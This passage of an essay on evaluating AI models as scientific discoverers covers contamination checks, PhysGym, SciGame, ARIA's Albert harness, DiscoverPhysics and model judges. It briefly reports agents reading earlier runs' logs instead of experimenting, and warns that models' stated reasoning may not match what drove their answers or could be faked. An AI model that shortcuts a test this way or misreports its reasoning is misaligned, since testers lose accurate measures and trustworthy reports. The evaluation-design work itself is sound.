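When a model's probabilities are available, testers can measure how likely it is to produce the true law. *LLM-SR* (2024) gave Mixtral, an open model, the description of a scientific problem and calculated its *perplexity* for the correct equation. Perplexity is the inverse of the (geometric) average probability that a model gives to each successive piece of a text. Suppose an equation has ten pieces. If the model gives each piece a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.1 and the chance of writing the whole equation is 35%, so the equation's novelty is 1.5 bits. If each piece has a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4, the chance is about one in a million, and the novelty is 20 bits.

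The results suggested that Mixtral had memorised many of the equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, a standard source of problems for testing equation discovery. But a model can easily predict a short, conventional equation even if it was not trained on it. A fairer test would compare each true equation with false ones of the same length and shape, such as the same law with a different exponent. Membership inference attacks are general methods for deciding whether a model was trained on a particular text, but Michael Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that in most settings they did barely better than guessing on large language models.

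Speed is another sign of prior knowledge, and testers can observe it without access to the model's probabilities. The system in *LLM-SR* is designed to improve its equations over many rounds, but on the Feynman problems it reached a low error within very few, often in the first. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) saw the same sudden drop in error when a small Llama model worked on Feynman problems, but not when it worked on their own new problems.

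A subject may answer quickly because it is clever, so speed is most informative when testers can work out how much evidence the answer required. In the box world, a subject that regularly names the complete law after three readings, instead of 30 or 40, has very probably had access to the list of 512 laws.

### PhysGym and the effect of names

Familiar names can remind a subject of a scientific law, so researchers often remove them. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026), which compares methods of choosing experiments and fitting formulas, removes scientific cues from three of its four sets of problems. It keeps them in the fourth, ForceBench, because that set's designers meant subjects to use physical information.

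In *PHYSGYM*, Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025) measured how much such cues contribute. For each of 97 physics problems, the subject has up to 100 experiments to find the equation, and in each experiment sets the variables and reads off one result. Each problem comes in four versions. The first describes the physical situation and explains every variable. The second leaves out the situation. The third also leaves out what the variables mean but keeps customary symbols such as m for mass. The fourth also replaces those symbols with var_1, var_2 and so on.

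| What the subject receives | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation, meanings and symbols | 66.0% | 62.9% | 22.7% |
| Meanings and symbols | 49.5% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| Symbols only | 36.1% | 32.0% | 21.6% |
| None of these | 30.9% | 27.8% | 12.4% |

These models are old, but their results matter for test design. Gemini and o4-mini lost more than half of their successes when the text was removed. Their successful runs also took more experiments, rising from an average of about 11 to 21 for Gemini and from 7 to 20 for o4-mini. Both models could solve problems with ten or more variables only with the full text.

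The text could have helped a model remember the equation or derive it from physics it already knew, since every problem can be solved on paper. We can't tell which from Chen and colleagues' scores, but neither is discovery by experiment. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than Flash. It did much better than Flash in the two versions with the most text and about equally well in the other two. Testers who had used only the full text would have mistaken Pro's higher score for progress at making discoveries.

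PhysGym gives strong evidence that names help. Chen and colleagues also argue that names and context sometimes do harm, but they give little evidence for this, and their two main examples are weaker than they look. In one, the charge on a surface is σ = 2ε₀E₀a/√(a² − r²). Every model failed when given the symbols without their meanings, while Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded after 14 experiments when given neither. The failed formulas mostly had the form ε₀E₀ times a function of a/r, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a bias from the symbols. But the true equation also has that form, as dividing top and bottom by a shows. In the other example, a charged ball slides in a rotating tube, and the correct speed is 4√(13/23) times √(kqQ/mL³). When the variables were explained, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 3.0072 times the same root, which the paper presents as a failure. But 4√(13/23) is 3.0072 to four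 decimal places, so the answer was numerically right.

Even the barest version uses real laws, which a subject may recognise from the shape of the data. In an invented world, testers can also check that the meaningless names are neutral by drawing new names for the same world. If the score changes noticeably, the old names contained a hint.

### Runs without experiments

In a *no-experiment run*, the subject receives the usual instructions and must state the law without making any observations. If it succeeds, it must have had prior knowledge, found a clue in the instructions, or been lucky. Testers can use this check with any model, even one whose training text and probabilities are secret. The run needs a separate session, and the subject must not learn whether it was right, or it could use the answer later.

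Shojaee and colleagues used such runs to remove guessable problems. They rewrote the Feynman equations to solve for a different variable, then dropped every rewritten problem that a language model could solve without data. GPT-4o-mini still solved 7.2% of the 111 remaining problems without data, while the best system solved 31.5% with data. One round of filtering is therefore not enough, and testers need to repeat the check with every new subject.

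Wrong guesses are stronger evidence that a subject lacked the knowledge when they come from more worlds. Suppose a subject makes one guess in each of 24 box worlds and gets none right. If its chance of guessing right is p, the chance of 24 failures is (1 − p)²⁴, which falls to 5% when p is 11.7%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that p is below 11.7%, which is a weak bound. For n worlds the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, so getting it below 1% takes 299 worlds. A generator can easily supply that many, and the runs are short, so testers needn't limit this check to the worlds they use in the main test.

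The testers can't get the same assurance by asking five times in each of the 24 worlds. A model whose default guess is a simple product will write y = a × b almost every time, and repeating a wrong guess adds no evidence. If the five guesses in each world are always identical, the bound stays at 11.7%. It would fall to 2.5% if all 120 guesses were independent, but the testers shouldn't assume that. Asking for five different laws in each world is more useful. If none is right in any of the 24 worlds, the testers can be 95% confident that the subject's five best guesses include the true law in fewer than 11.7% of worlds.

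No-experiment runs are bad at detecting a leaked generator. A subject that knows all 512 possible laws would still guess the right one only about once in 512 attempts, so testers would need 1,533 worlds to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct guess. They can learn more by asking the subject, before it experiments, what kinds of law it expects. Many subjects might suggest that the switch changes the sign, but one that suggests it does so only when a + b > 10 has probably seen the generator.

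### SciGame's paired worlds

*SciGame* tests the subject both without experiments and under other conditions, to show what observations add. Besides the 24 recent laws, it uses 20 classical ones, such as Ohm's law and the law of the pendulum. Each law has an original and an altered version with the same inputs and instruments. The instructions warn the subject that the world may not follow familiar laws.

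In the identification task, the subject receives a formula that combines both versions, (1 − s) × original + s × altered, and has to find out whether s is 0 or 1. In the open discovery task, it receives no candidate formulas.

Each task has three protocols, in which the subject receives no observations, receives a fixed set of four, or chooses its own experiments. In the third, it must state at least two hypotheses, say how confident it is in each, and predict the result under each before seeing the result. It may stop only when its confidence in one hypothesis reaches a set threshold.

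A run counts as a loose success if every prediction for a set of hidden inputs is close enough to the truth, and as an exact success if it also finds the true formula. Nine models did every task three times, so each model's score is based on 60 runs for classical laws and 72 for recent ones. The table gives the results for open discovery, with the average of the nine models first and GPT-6 Astra's score second.

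| Laws and observations | Original, loose | Original, exact | Altered, loose | Altered, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, none | 49.1% / 56.7% | 30.0% / 36.7% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Classical, four fixed | 83.5% / 100% | 52.4% / 66.7% | 13.7% / 20.0% | 0% / 0% |
| Classical, chosen | 65.6% / 100% | 39.8% / 63.3% | 36.1% / 95.0% | 0.2% / 1.7% |
| Recent, none | 11.0% / 23.6% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
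| Recent, four fixed | 52.5% / 90.3% | 17.0% / 20.8% | 25.8% / 41.7% | 8.6% / 9.7% |
| Recent, chosen | 46.6% / 100% | 12.5% / 19.4% | 34.7% / 98.6% | 8.6% / 16.7% |

The averages come from the scores *SciGame* reports for each model. Its text gives 58.6% for exact success on original classical laws with four observations, but the nine scores average 52.4%.

Without observations, the models predicted about half of the original classical laws and none of the altered ones, so the alterations were hard to guess. The nearly 1,200 failed runs are weaker evidence of this than the same number of independent tests would be, because each model guessed at only 44 different laws, and models that have read much the same text will tend to make the same wrong guesses. With 44 laws, the upper bound on each model's rate of correct guesses is 6.6%.

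A law's recent date is weak evidence that a model lacked the knowledge to work it out. No model stated any of the recent laws exactly without observations, but even a model that guessed the straight line for davemaoite could not have guessed its constants, 533 and 2.4. By the loose measure, Astra succeeded in 23.6% of runs, so it could work out some of these laws from the description and the physics it already knew.

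Experiments sometimes did not improve weaker models' scores. By the loose standard of success, DeepSeek-V4 Flash succeeded on 51.7% of original classical laws with no observations and on 48.3% when it could experiment. Qwen3.7 Plus fell from 51.7% to 36.7%. Some of these failures may come from breaking the rule about when to stop, which counts as failure even if the formula is right. But a tester who saw only the scores with experiments might have credited both models with discovering laws that they could have recited.

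In identification, the runs without observations show which law a model prefers. Astra picked the right classical law in 98.3% of original worlds and 0% of altered ones, because it nearly always chose the familiar version. Averaged over both, that is no better than chance. The preference was easy to overturn, since with recent laws, where Astra could choose its experiments, it succeeded in over 95% of runs in both versions after a single experiment.

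*SciGame* also reports that fixed observations work better than chosen experiments when subjects have at most eight of either. On altered recent laws, Astra's loose success rate was 65.3% with eight fixed observations and 30.6% within eight steps of its own choosing. This comparison is unfair to chosen experiments because only subjects given fixed observations had to answer after eight. If a subject choosing its own experiments continued to a ninth step, the run counted as a failure at eight even if the subject could already have given a good answer.

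### Do familiar laws get in the way?

With four observations, the models found the exact formula for about half of the classical laws and none of the altered ones. *SciGame* suggests that familiar laws may keep models from accepting unfamiliar ones. However, the altered laws are also more complicated. The altered Ohm's law, for example, appears to change the exponent for resistance, raise the resulting current to the power of 1.2, and add a term in which voltage and resistance interact.

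A subject that had never heard of Ohm but knew the form of this altered law would still have to find a constant, two exponents and the strength of the interaction. Four observations could at best determine those four numbers, leaving none to check them. The original law is much easier to find, since whole-number exponents are among the first things anyone would try. Shojaee and colleagues dealt with this difference in difficulty by keeping their rewritten equations within the originals' range of complexity. *SciGame* describes no such control.

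Several of its results suggest that complexity explains much of the drop, at least for the strongest models. In identification with four observations, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra succeeded loosely in every altered classical world, so they could accept an altered law once they saw it written down. In open discovery, where it chose its own experiments, Astra succeeded loosely in 95% of altered classical worlds but found the exact formula in only 1.7%. A subject that kept assuming Ohm's law could not have predicted so well. Strong models seem to have usually missed the exact formula because they fitted a polynomial, which can match a curve closely without having the form of the underlying law.

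Altering the recent laws also cut average success with four observations by about half on both measures, even though these laws were much less familiar to begin with and the changes were modest. Most involved a single substitution. For davemaoite, the designers replaced P with 36 + (P − 36)²/88, which bends the straight line but leaves its ends in place. At 80 gigapascals, this lowers the temperature from 725 kelvin to 672.

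For weaker models, the scores fit either explanation. DeepSeek's loose success with chosen experiments fell from 48.3% on original classical laws to 6.7% on altered ones. Memory could have misled it in the altered worlds, or only helped it with the originals. Zhang found models reverting to real physics in the middle of a calculation, so familiar laws can mislead them. Worlds with meaningless names would help to show how often this happens, but *SciGame* has none.

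### Knowledge that a guess does not reveal

A subject can know something and still fail to say it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models roughly 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book, and collected 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This result shows that even many failed guesses cannot prove that knowledge is absent, though larger models may be better at saying what they know, and a scientific law isn't quite like an author's name.

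Recognising an answer is often easier than producing one, so testers can show the subject eight laws, one of them true, and ask it to choose without observing the world. In 24 worlds, a subject with no knowledge would be right about three times, and would be right seven or more times in only 2% of such tests. All eight laws must come from the same generator, because if seven were odd and one looked like real physics, the subject would choose the familiar one, as Astra did in SciGame.

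Observations can also remind a subject of a law that it would never have guessed. Nobody would propose Numberwang's variant of the hailstone sequence without a hint, but a few examples could be enough to remind a subject of the original. *SciGame* contains a clearer case. With four observations, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra succeeded loosely in every run on the original classical laws, compared with 50–60% of runs without observations. One of these laws is Poiseuille's, which gives the rate at which a liquid flows through a tube from four inputs: pressure, radius, length and viscosity. A subject that knew only that the flow was a product of powers would have to find four exponents and a constant, which four readings cannot determine. The models must therefore have either remembered the law or assumed whole-number exponents.

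Testers can look for this kind of recall by stopping the subject before it has enough evidence. In the box world, readings taken with the switch off don't show which of the four sign rules applies. The testers let the subject take as many of these readings as it likes, then ask for the complete law. A subject without prior knowledge should get the sign rule right in about a quarter of worlds at most, or six out of 24. It would get 11 or more right by luck only about 2% of the time. This check is stronger than a no-experiment run because the subject has seen the box at work, which could remind it of something it already knows. The check still won't detect a subject that knows only the range, since the range contains all four rules. To detect that knowledge, testers have to rely on the subject's speed and on what it expects beforehand.

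If the subject does guess some laws, testers shouldn't measure its rate of discovery by subtracting its no-experiment score from its full score. Astra succeeded loosely on 56.7% of the original classical laws without observations and on all of them with experiments. The difference of 43.3 points may understate its rate of discovery, because Astra might have discovered many of the laws it already knew if it had not known them. A better measure is its success rate in the worlds where it could not guess the law, which was 100%. Even this rate may be too high, because the observations could have reminded Astra of laws it had failed to guess.

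## Running the test and judging the answer

After checking the worlds and the subject's prior knowledge, the testers should publish the test conditions before the first run. Most subjects score higher with more readings, less noise or another attempt, and anyone who has already seen results can find a good reason to prefer the conditions that produced the best ones.

### What to fix before the first run

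The table gives the main decisions, with settings that would suit the invented box with two dials, a switch and 512 possible laws.

| Condition | Why it matters | Setting for the box |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment budget | With too few readings nobody can find the law, and with unlimited readings a subject needn't choose them well | 40 readings |
| Noise | It hides small effects and makes it worth repeating a reading | Random error of about 0.001 |
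| Tools | Code lets a subject fit curves that it could not work out in words | Python, without programs that search for formulas |
| Memory | Notes from an earlier run may contain the answer | Notes within a run only |
| Network access | The subject could look up the test or consult another AI system | None |
| Attempts | More attempts give more chances of one success | One in each of 24 worlds |
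| Retirement | A world is no longer new once its law or the record of a run gets out | When every subject in the comparison has finished |

Two papers that use the same worlds can still run different tests. DiscoverPhysics allows 16 rounds of experiments with a noise level of 0.05. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) uses three of its worlds with ten rounds and a noise level of 0.075, which makes the task harder. For one of the three, however, the agent first built up a bank of experience in nine other DiscoverPhysics worlds, which probably makes it easier. The resulting scores are therefore not usefully comparable with the original ones. A limit on rounds also limits evidence only loosely, because a subject can request several experiments in one round, so it is better to count readings.

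How much noise a subject can tolerate depends on the world. Wiemann and colleagues varied the noise in two DiscoverPhysics worlds. In a world with two particles, the subjects' explanations collapsed once the noise passed 20%. In a world with 26 particles, Claude Opus 4.7 still explained the law well at 50%. It had noticed that two identical experiments gave very different results, and planned to average over repeated trials. The solver that checks whether a world is solvable should therefore be tested under the same noise as the subject.

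Testers also need a way to prove they didn't change the conditions later. Zhang, who tested models in three worlds with unfamiliar physics, registered the rules for each world under a locked label in the project's code repository. Zhang also warns that a model's answers differ from run to run, so a second tester following the same rules will not get identical answers.

Several subjects can investigate the same world as long as no information passes between them. But each run of a commercial model sends the instructions and all the results to its developer's computers, which creates a small risk of a leak. ARC Prize accepts the same risk for its semi-private games. Testers can reduce the risk by running all the subjects within a few days and not using the world again.

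### The Albert experiment

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (5 June 2026) describes a test by ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds scientific research. People had told the agency that a model trained on existing text could only find variations on rules in that text. To test this, ARIA built five virtual worlds and a harness called Albert to investigate them.

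Albert divides the work among five agents. The Explorer takes some first readings. The Theorist then proposes several hypotheses, with an experiment for each, and the Director picks the most useful one to test. The Technician runs that experiment but must not plan its own research. When the records grow too long for the model to read at once, the Chronicler condenses them. The cycle repeats until the Director submits a theory or 24 hours pass.

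The worlds cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each has three to six simulated instruments and about five rules, all unlike those on Earth. ARIA has not published the rules, to keep them out of the training data of future models. It ran each model three times in each world, kept the best run, and counted the rules the model had found. So far it has tested only Gemini and GPT models.

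| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relationships | All but one | All |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |
| Genetics | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |
| Physics | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |

If every world has exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at most 16. In each of the last three worlds, there were rules that no model found. ARIA reports a large improvement over the six months before June, and newer models have appeared since. The scores are good for rules that no textbook contains. But ARIA reports no runs without experiments, so it isn't clear how many rules a model could have guessed from the names of the instruments and general knowledge of how ecosystems work.

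In early runs, some agents could see the logs of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of experimenting. ARIA remarks that this was not irrational. A scientist who found a predecessor's notebook would read it too. But if agents can read earlier logs, a third run could continue the first two, and the best of three 24-hour runs would really be one 72-hour run. ARIA therefore isolated the runs from one another and restricted the agents' memory.

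Earlier conclusions can help a weak subject a great deal. In *EvoSCM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.6, on DiscoverPhysics, where it didn't pass in any world. When they gave it the causal models that GPT-5.6 Sol had worked out, it passed at least once in 63.6% of the worlds. They rightly present this as evidence that one model can use another's findings. In a test of discovery, though, counting those passes would credit Qwen with what GPT-5.6 Sol had discovered.

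ARIA tested different tools and kinds of memory on a separate task, in which Albert had to make the best possible material from 40 compounds and lost points for every experiment. Some versions of Albert could write their own programs, some could keep general advice from earlier runs (but no specific answers), and some could do both. Four models each made 50 attempts with every arrangement. The additions helped surprisingly little on average, and writing code sometimes led to long debugging sessions. This result may not carry over to the five worlds, where the task is to find a law rather than a good mixture, but it is still a reason to try out tools on practice worlds before deciding which to use.

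### Counting the best run and ignoring wrong rules

Choosing the best of three runs raises a score even if the subject learns nothing between them. Suppose a subject has an independent 50% chance of finding each of five rules in any run. On average, it will find 2.5 rules in a single run and 3.4 in the best of three. In DiscoverPhysics, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of single attempts, but it passed at least one of three attempts in 43.1% of worlds.

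The best of three runs shows what a model can sometimes do, but it is a misleading measure of what a scientist would get from the model, because the tester needs the hidden rules to know which run was best. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini attempt each of 118 problems with real scientific data many times and then select one of its own answers. Going from five attempts to 20 raised the best score by about five percentage points, both for how well the proposed law fitted new data and for how scientifically sound it was. The scores of the answers the model selected rose by less than two points. When the model chose among five answers, 60% of its choices were worse than another available answer on one measure and no better on the other.

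Testers who want to allow three attempts can have the subject choose one of its three theories before anyone grades them. Otherwise, they should report the average result as well as the best one.

ARIA also subtracts nothing for wrong rules, although it gives no credit for partly correct ones. A subject could get full marks by listing 20 plausible rules, as long as the five true ones were among them. Nothing suggests that Albert did this. But a theory with five true rules and seven false ones scores the same as one with only the five true ones, and a scientist who relied on the longer theory would often go wrong.

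A common remedy is to combine *recall*, the share of the true rules that the subject found, with *precision*, the share of its stated rules that are true. The combined score, called F1, is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a world has five rules, a subject that lists 20 rules, including all five, has a recall of 100%, a precision of 25% and an F1 of 40%. A subject that states three of the five and no false ones has a recall of 60%, a precision of 100% and an F1 of 75%. Testers can also include a world in which nothing unusual happens, like the control scene in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, and count the rules that the subject invents there.

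### Whether a model's worlds favour models

At the end of its report, ARIA asks whether worlds that models have helped to write are "rigged in the models' favour". This could happen without any leak. A model asked for a surprising ecological rule will tend to choose one that comes to it readily, and a copy of the model will tend to consider the same rule early when given strange ecological data. Suppose a model picks one of its 20 favourite rules half the time. For a copy of that model, each favourite has a probability of 1/40, or a novelty of 5.3 bits, compared with about 10 bits if the model had chosen evenly among 1,000 rules. But a model may gain nothing from having written a world, as seems to have happened with GPT-6 Astra's scenes for LongChang.

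Testers could measure how much models benefit from investigating worlds they wrote themselves by having two models from different developers write ten worlds each and then investigate all 20. Suppose model A finds 60% of the rules in its own worlds and 50% in B's, while B finds 50% in its own and 40% in A's. The models average 55% in their own worlds and 45% in each other's, a difference of ten points. This comparison works even if one model is stronger or writes harder worlds, because both averages include both models and both sets of worlds.

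It would miss any bias that the two models share, and they probably share a good deal because they learned from much the same text. To look for shared bias, testers could give the same worlds to people, or compare the models' scores in these worlds with their scores in randomly generated ones. If models did much better than people in model-written worlds but not in random ones, that would suggest that ARIA's worry was justified.

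### Prediction, exact law and mechanism

Before grading a theory, the testers have to decide what counts as success. They can require the subject to predict experiments it has not seen, to state the exact law, or to explain the mechanism. In the box whose law is y = √a × ln b, with a sign that flips when the switch is on and b is above 5, a subject could predict new readings well without any formula by taking readings across the dial settings and drawing smooth curves between them. To state the exact law, it would need that formula or an equivalent one. To explain the mechanism, it would have to understand that the two dials multiply each other's effects and that the switch matters only when b is above 5.

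Tests differ in how they score the answer. According to *Model Discovery Agent*, NewtonBench mainly checks whether the submitted formula is equivalent to the hidden one. SciGym, where the subject has to find missing reactions in a simulated biological network, scores both the reactions and how well the completed network predicts the system's behavior. *Model Discovery Agent* itself scores only forecasts of the effects of new interventions.

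Predictions are the easiest to grade, because a program can score them without a written answer. But a flexible enough curve will fit almost anything. Huang and colleagues examined 9,279 cases in which two models had proposed laws for the same real data and one law fitted better than the other. The better-fitting law was also the more scientifically valid one in only 53.6% of cases, counting ties as half, where chance would give 50%. In a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist.

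Testers can make prediction a stricter standard in two ways. One is to reject any law that is really a table of stored values or has too many adjustable constants, as Huang and colleagues do. The other is to ask about conditions that the subject could not explore. If the box's dials stop at 7 during the test, the tester can ask the subject to predict readings at 9, where the true formula should still work but a curve drawn through the earlier readings probably won't.

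Requiring the exact law prevents a subject from succeeding by curve-fitting, but it can make a nearly complete discovery look like a failure. Zhao and colleagues also asked subjects to state which genes activate or repress which others in 45 simulated gene networks. With its ordinary harness, GPT-5.6 Luna had an average F1 of 81.5% but got the entire network right only 18.5% of the time. In SciGame, GPT-6 Astra made good predictions for most altered classical laws but almost never stated one exactly.

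Scientists most want an explanation, because someone who understands why a law holds can tell when it will stop holding. Explanations are also the hardest answers to grade, because the same mechanism can be described in many ways.

### DiscoverPhysics

In May 2026, Wiemann and colleagues released DiscoverPhysics, which combines prediction with explanation. Eleven of its 22 worlds are private. In some worlds the force between particles fades unusually fast, and in one it alternates between attraction and repulsion.

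The subject can launch particles and measure their paths. It can also propose a law and have a program fit the law's constants to the data so far. At the end, it submits a short explanation and a Python function that calculates how particles move.

To pass, a subject's function must predict the paths of particles it has not seen with a normalised error below 0.1, and its explanation must score at least 0.9 out of 1. The error is the average squared distance between the predicted and true positions, divided by the variance of the true paths so that worlds where particles travel far don't count for more. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the explanation using a marking scheme written by an expert.

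Eleven models made five attempts in each world.

| Model | Average explanation score | Typical normalised error | Single attempts that passed | Worlds passed at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
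| Qwen3-235B | 0.24 | 1.0 | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

The other four models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 and two open models from OpenAI, never passed. Only Opus 4.7 passed about half of the worlds, and only if one success in five attempts is enough, although Wiemann and colleagues write in their summary that the strongest models did.

GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but did not give the best explanations. Some of its failures had little to do with science. In one world with an ordinary inverse-square force, it found the right force in four of five runs but still failed, because the program it had written to calculate paths broke down when a hidden test sent a particle straight through the source, where the force becomes enormous. Testers can avoid this by supplying the path-calculating program, so that the subject provides only the force.

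### Choosing experiments

Wiemann and colleagues repeated the test with random starting conditions for the particles to find out whether the subjects chose their experiments well. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better with their own experiments. Opus 4.7 kept improving as its budget rose from two rounds to 16. GPT-5.5 was ahead with two, four and eight rounds. After four rounds its predictions became more accurate, but its pass rate and explanations stopped improving significantly. The open models did about as well with random experiments as with their own, which suggests that they made little use of the freedom to choose.

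Two runs by Opus 4.7 in the world with the alternating force show how much the choice of measurement period can matter. In one, it noticed that the particles' velocities rose and fell, measured them over longer periods, and found the law in four rounds. In the other, it guessed early that the force was constant in time. Like Wason's students, it then chose tests that its hypothesis was bound to pass, measuring over shorter and shorter periods that couldn't reveal the alternation. It submitted the wrong law after using five of its 16 rounds.

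Random experiments are a low standard of comparison, and a plan drawn up in advance by a physicist would be harder to beat. But an experiment by Zhao and colleagues also suggests that the choice of experiments matters considerably. It used EvoSCM, a harness in which the model keeps several competing explanations, picks the experiment for which their predictions differ most, writes down those predictions, and revises the explanations whose predictions fail. When the experiments were chosen at random instead, GPT-5.5's average explanation score fell from 75% to 47%, and its error rose from 0.0003 to 0.1.

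Wiemann and colleagues also looked for the main reason behind each of 50 runs whose predictions failed in the public worlds. Opus 4.7 failed most often because its experiments could not distinguish between its hypotheses (eight of 30 failures), and GPT-5.5 failed most often because it never considered the right kind of law (nine of 20). These counts are only a rough guide because Opus 4.7 did the classifying.

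### Newer scores

All eleven models predate the autumn 2026 releases, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, neither of which appears to have public DiscoverPhysics scores. In the most recent results, from Zhao and colleagues in September, GPT-5.5 passed at least once in 27.3% of worlds with the original harness and in 63.6% with EvoSCM. The model was the same, so the improvement came from the harness.

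The 63.6% is not comparable with the 36.4% in the table above. Zhao and colleagues describe the test as having 22 worlds, but all their figures for five attempts are multiples of 1/11. With 22 worlds, about half of the figures should have fallen between those multiples, so they probably used only the 11 public worlds, whose laws and marking schemes harness developers can see. One of their example runs also reaches round 59, which suggests a budget larger than the original 16 rounds, unless they count rounds differently.

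### Whether the process should count

A subject can reach the right law by bad reasoning. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined how often models reason badly. They ran three models more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight fields, from simulating molecules to identifying unknown ions in a solution. For a sample of runs, they labelled each step in the model's written record as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment, and linked the steps that depended on each other.

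In 68% of these records, the model obtained evidence but did not use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It revised a belief because of contrary evidence in only 26%. The model ignored evidence in 60% of records from tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, and in 82% of records from tasks that mostly required following a procedure.

These figures are shares of records in which a pattern occurred, so the models ignored some evidence in 68% of records, not 68% of their evidence. A long record can contain one harmless lapse among many good steps. The models ignored results most often when the procedure was already known, and doing so may do little damage there. The three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open OpenAI model) were not the newest even when the paper came out in April 2026. Sonnet 4.5 also did the labelling, although on 25 records its labels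 agreed with those of human experts slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that tests of answers alone cannot detect such failures and that better harnesses cannot repair them. They base the second claim on a statistical model in which the choice of harness accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, while reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%. But they compared just two simple harnesses. EvoSCM more than doubled the share of worlds in which GPT-5.5 passed, so a harness that organises the testing of hypotheses can evidently help a lot.

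The first claim is more convincing. If scientific ability includes choosing experiments and revising hypotheses, a final answer gives only indirect evidence of it. A subject that ignores contrary results may do well in one world and badly in the next. But a model's written reasoning is a poor basis for scoring, because some developers hide it and it may not describe what led to the answer. Ríos-García and colleagues suggest training models on the quality of their reasoning. This might make them reason better, or it might only teach them to say they are revising their hypotheses when they aren't.

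The subject's actions are harder to fake than its stated reasoning. If a generator made the world, a program can work out how many of the possible laws still fit after each reading. It can report how many laws each experiment ruled out and whether the subject had enough evidence when it answered. A subject that names the right sign rule without ever turning on the switch has guessed, however careful its reasoning sounds. Testers should publish these measurements next to the score but not use them to decide whether the subject passes, because a subject that finds the law by an unusual route should still pass.

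### When a model is the judge

A program can compare two formulas, but a person or a model has to grade explanations in words. Wiemann and colleagues publish an example answer that shows how a model judge can go wrong. In a world governed by a "fractional" version of the equation for gravity, Qwen3.5 answered that the force is attractive and falls with the square of the distance, with a constant of about 0.16. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an average squared error of 0.0005. The judge gave the explanation five out of ten because it described an ordinary inverse-square law and did not mention the fractional equation.

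But the inverse-square law may have been exactly right. In two dimensions, a fractional equation with exponent α produces a force proportional to 1/r^(3−2α), which is 1/r² when α is 1/2. The constant is then 1/(2π), or 0.159, a value Wiemann and colleagues mention when they discuss another run in this world. The judge also wrongly claimed that the ordinary equation gives an inverse-square force in two dimensions; it gives 1/r. So the subject seems to have stated the correct force and lost half its marks for not naming the equation behind it. In another world, the same judge gave full marks to an answer that described an outward push growing with distance but didn't use the marking scheme's name for it, "Hubble flow".

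Such a mistake affects every subject that gives the same answer, so more runs won't correct it. If the marking scheme is at fault, a second judge using the same scheme won't correct it either. Experts should read at least a few answers from every world, particularly those with excellent predictions but a low explanation score.

A judge may also favour models from its own family. Claude Opus 4.6 judged a contest that Claude Opus 4.7 won. Wiemann and colleagues point out that the judge preferred GPT-5.5's explanations at three of the four budgets, which makes a strong bias unlikely. A slight bias could still have decided the order at 16 rounds, where the averages were 0.61 and 0.59 with a standard error of 0.03 each. The pass mark makes small scoring errors matter more, because a single extra point turns a fail at eight into a pass at nine.

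Huang and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5.4-mini, more thoroughly. Five experts graded 135 of the answers whose structure it had assessed. The judge's agreement with the majority was 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which was within the range of the experts' agreement with one another. But GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the 14 models tested, and good average agreement can hide a consistent error on a single problem. ARIA had Gemini and GPT models vote on Albert's theories. The scores were the same whichever model judged, and people checked many of them, but both judges again belonged to model families being tested.

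Judges work best when they have little to decide, so testers can ask them separate questions, such as "Does the answer state that the force changes direction over time?", instead of asking for a mark out of ten. Testers should also remove the subject's name from the answer, use judges from model families that are not being tested, and let a person settle disagreements.

### Scoring the 24 boxes

A program can grade answers about the box without a judge. Suppose a subject investigates 24 boxes under the conditions in the first table and submits a formula for each. The program compares each formula with the sealed law at 1,000 random settings and accepts it if the two agree to within 1% at no fewer than 98% of them. The remaining 2% allows for sign rules, since a subject cannot tell from a few readings whether the sign flips at exactly 5 or at 5.05. None of the 512 laws needs more than three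 numerical constants, so the program also rejects any formula that has more.

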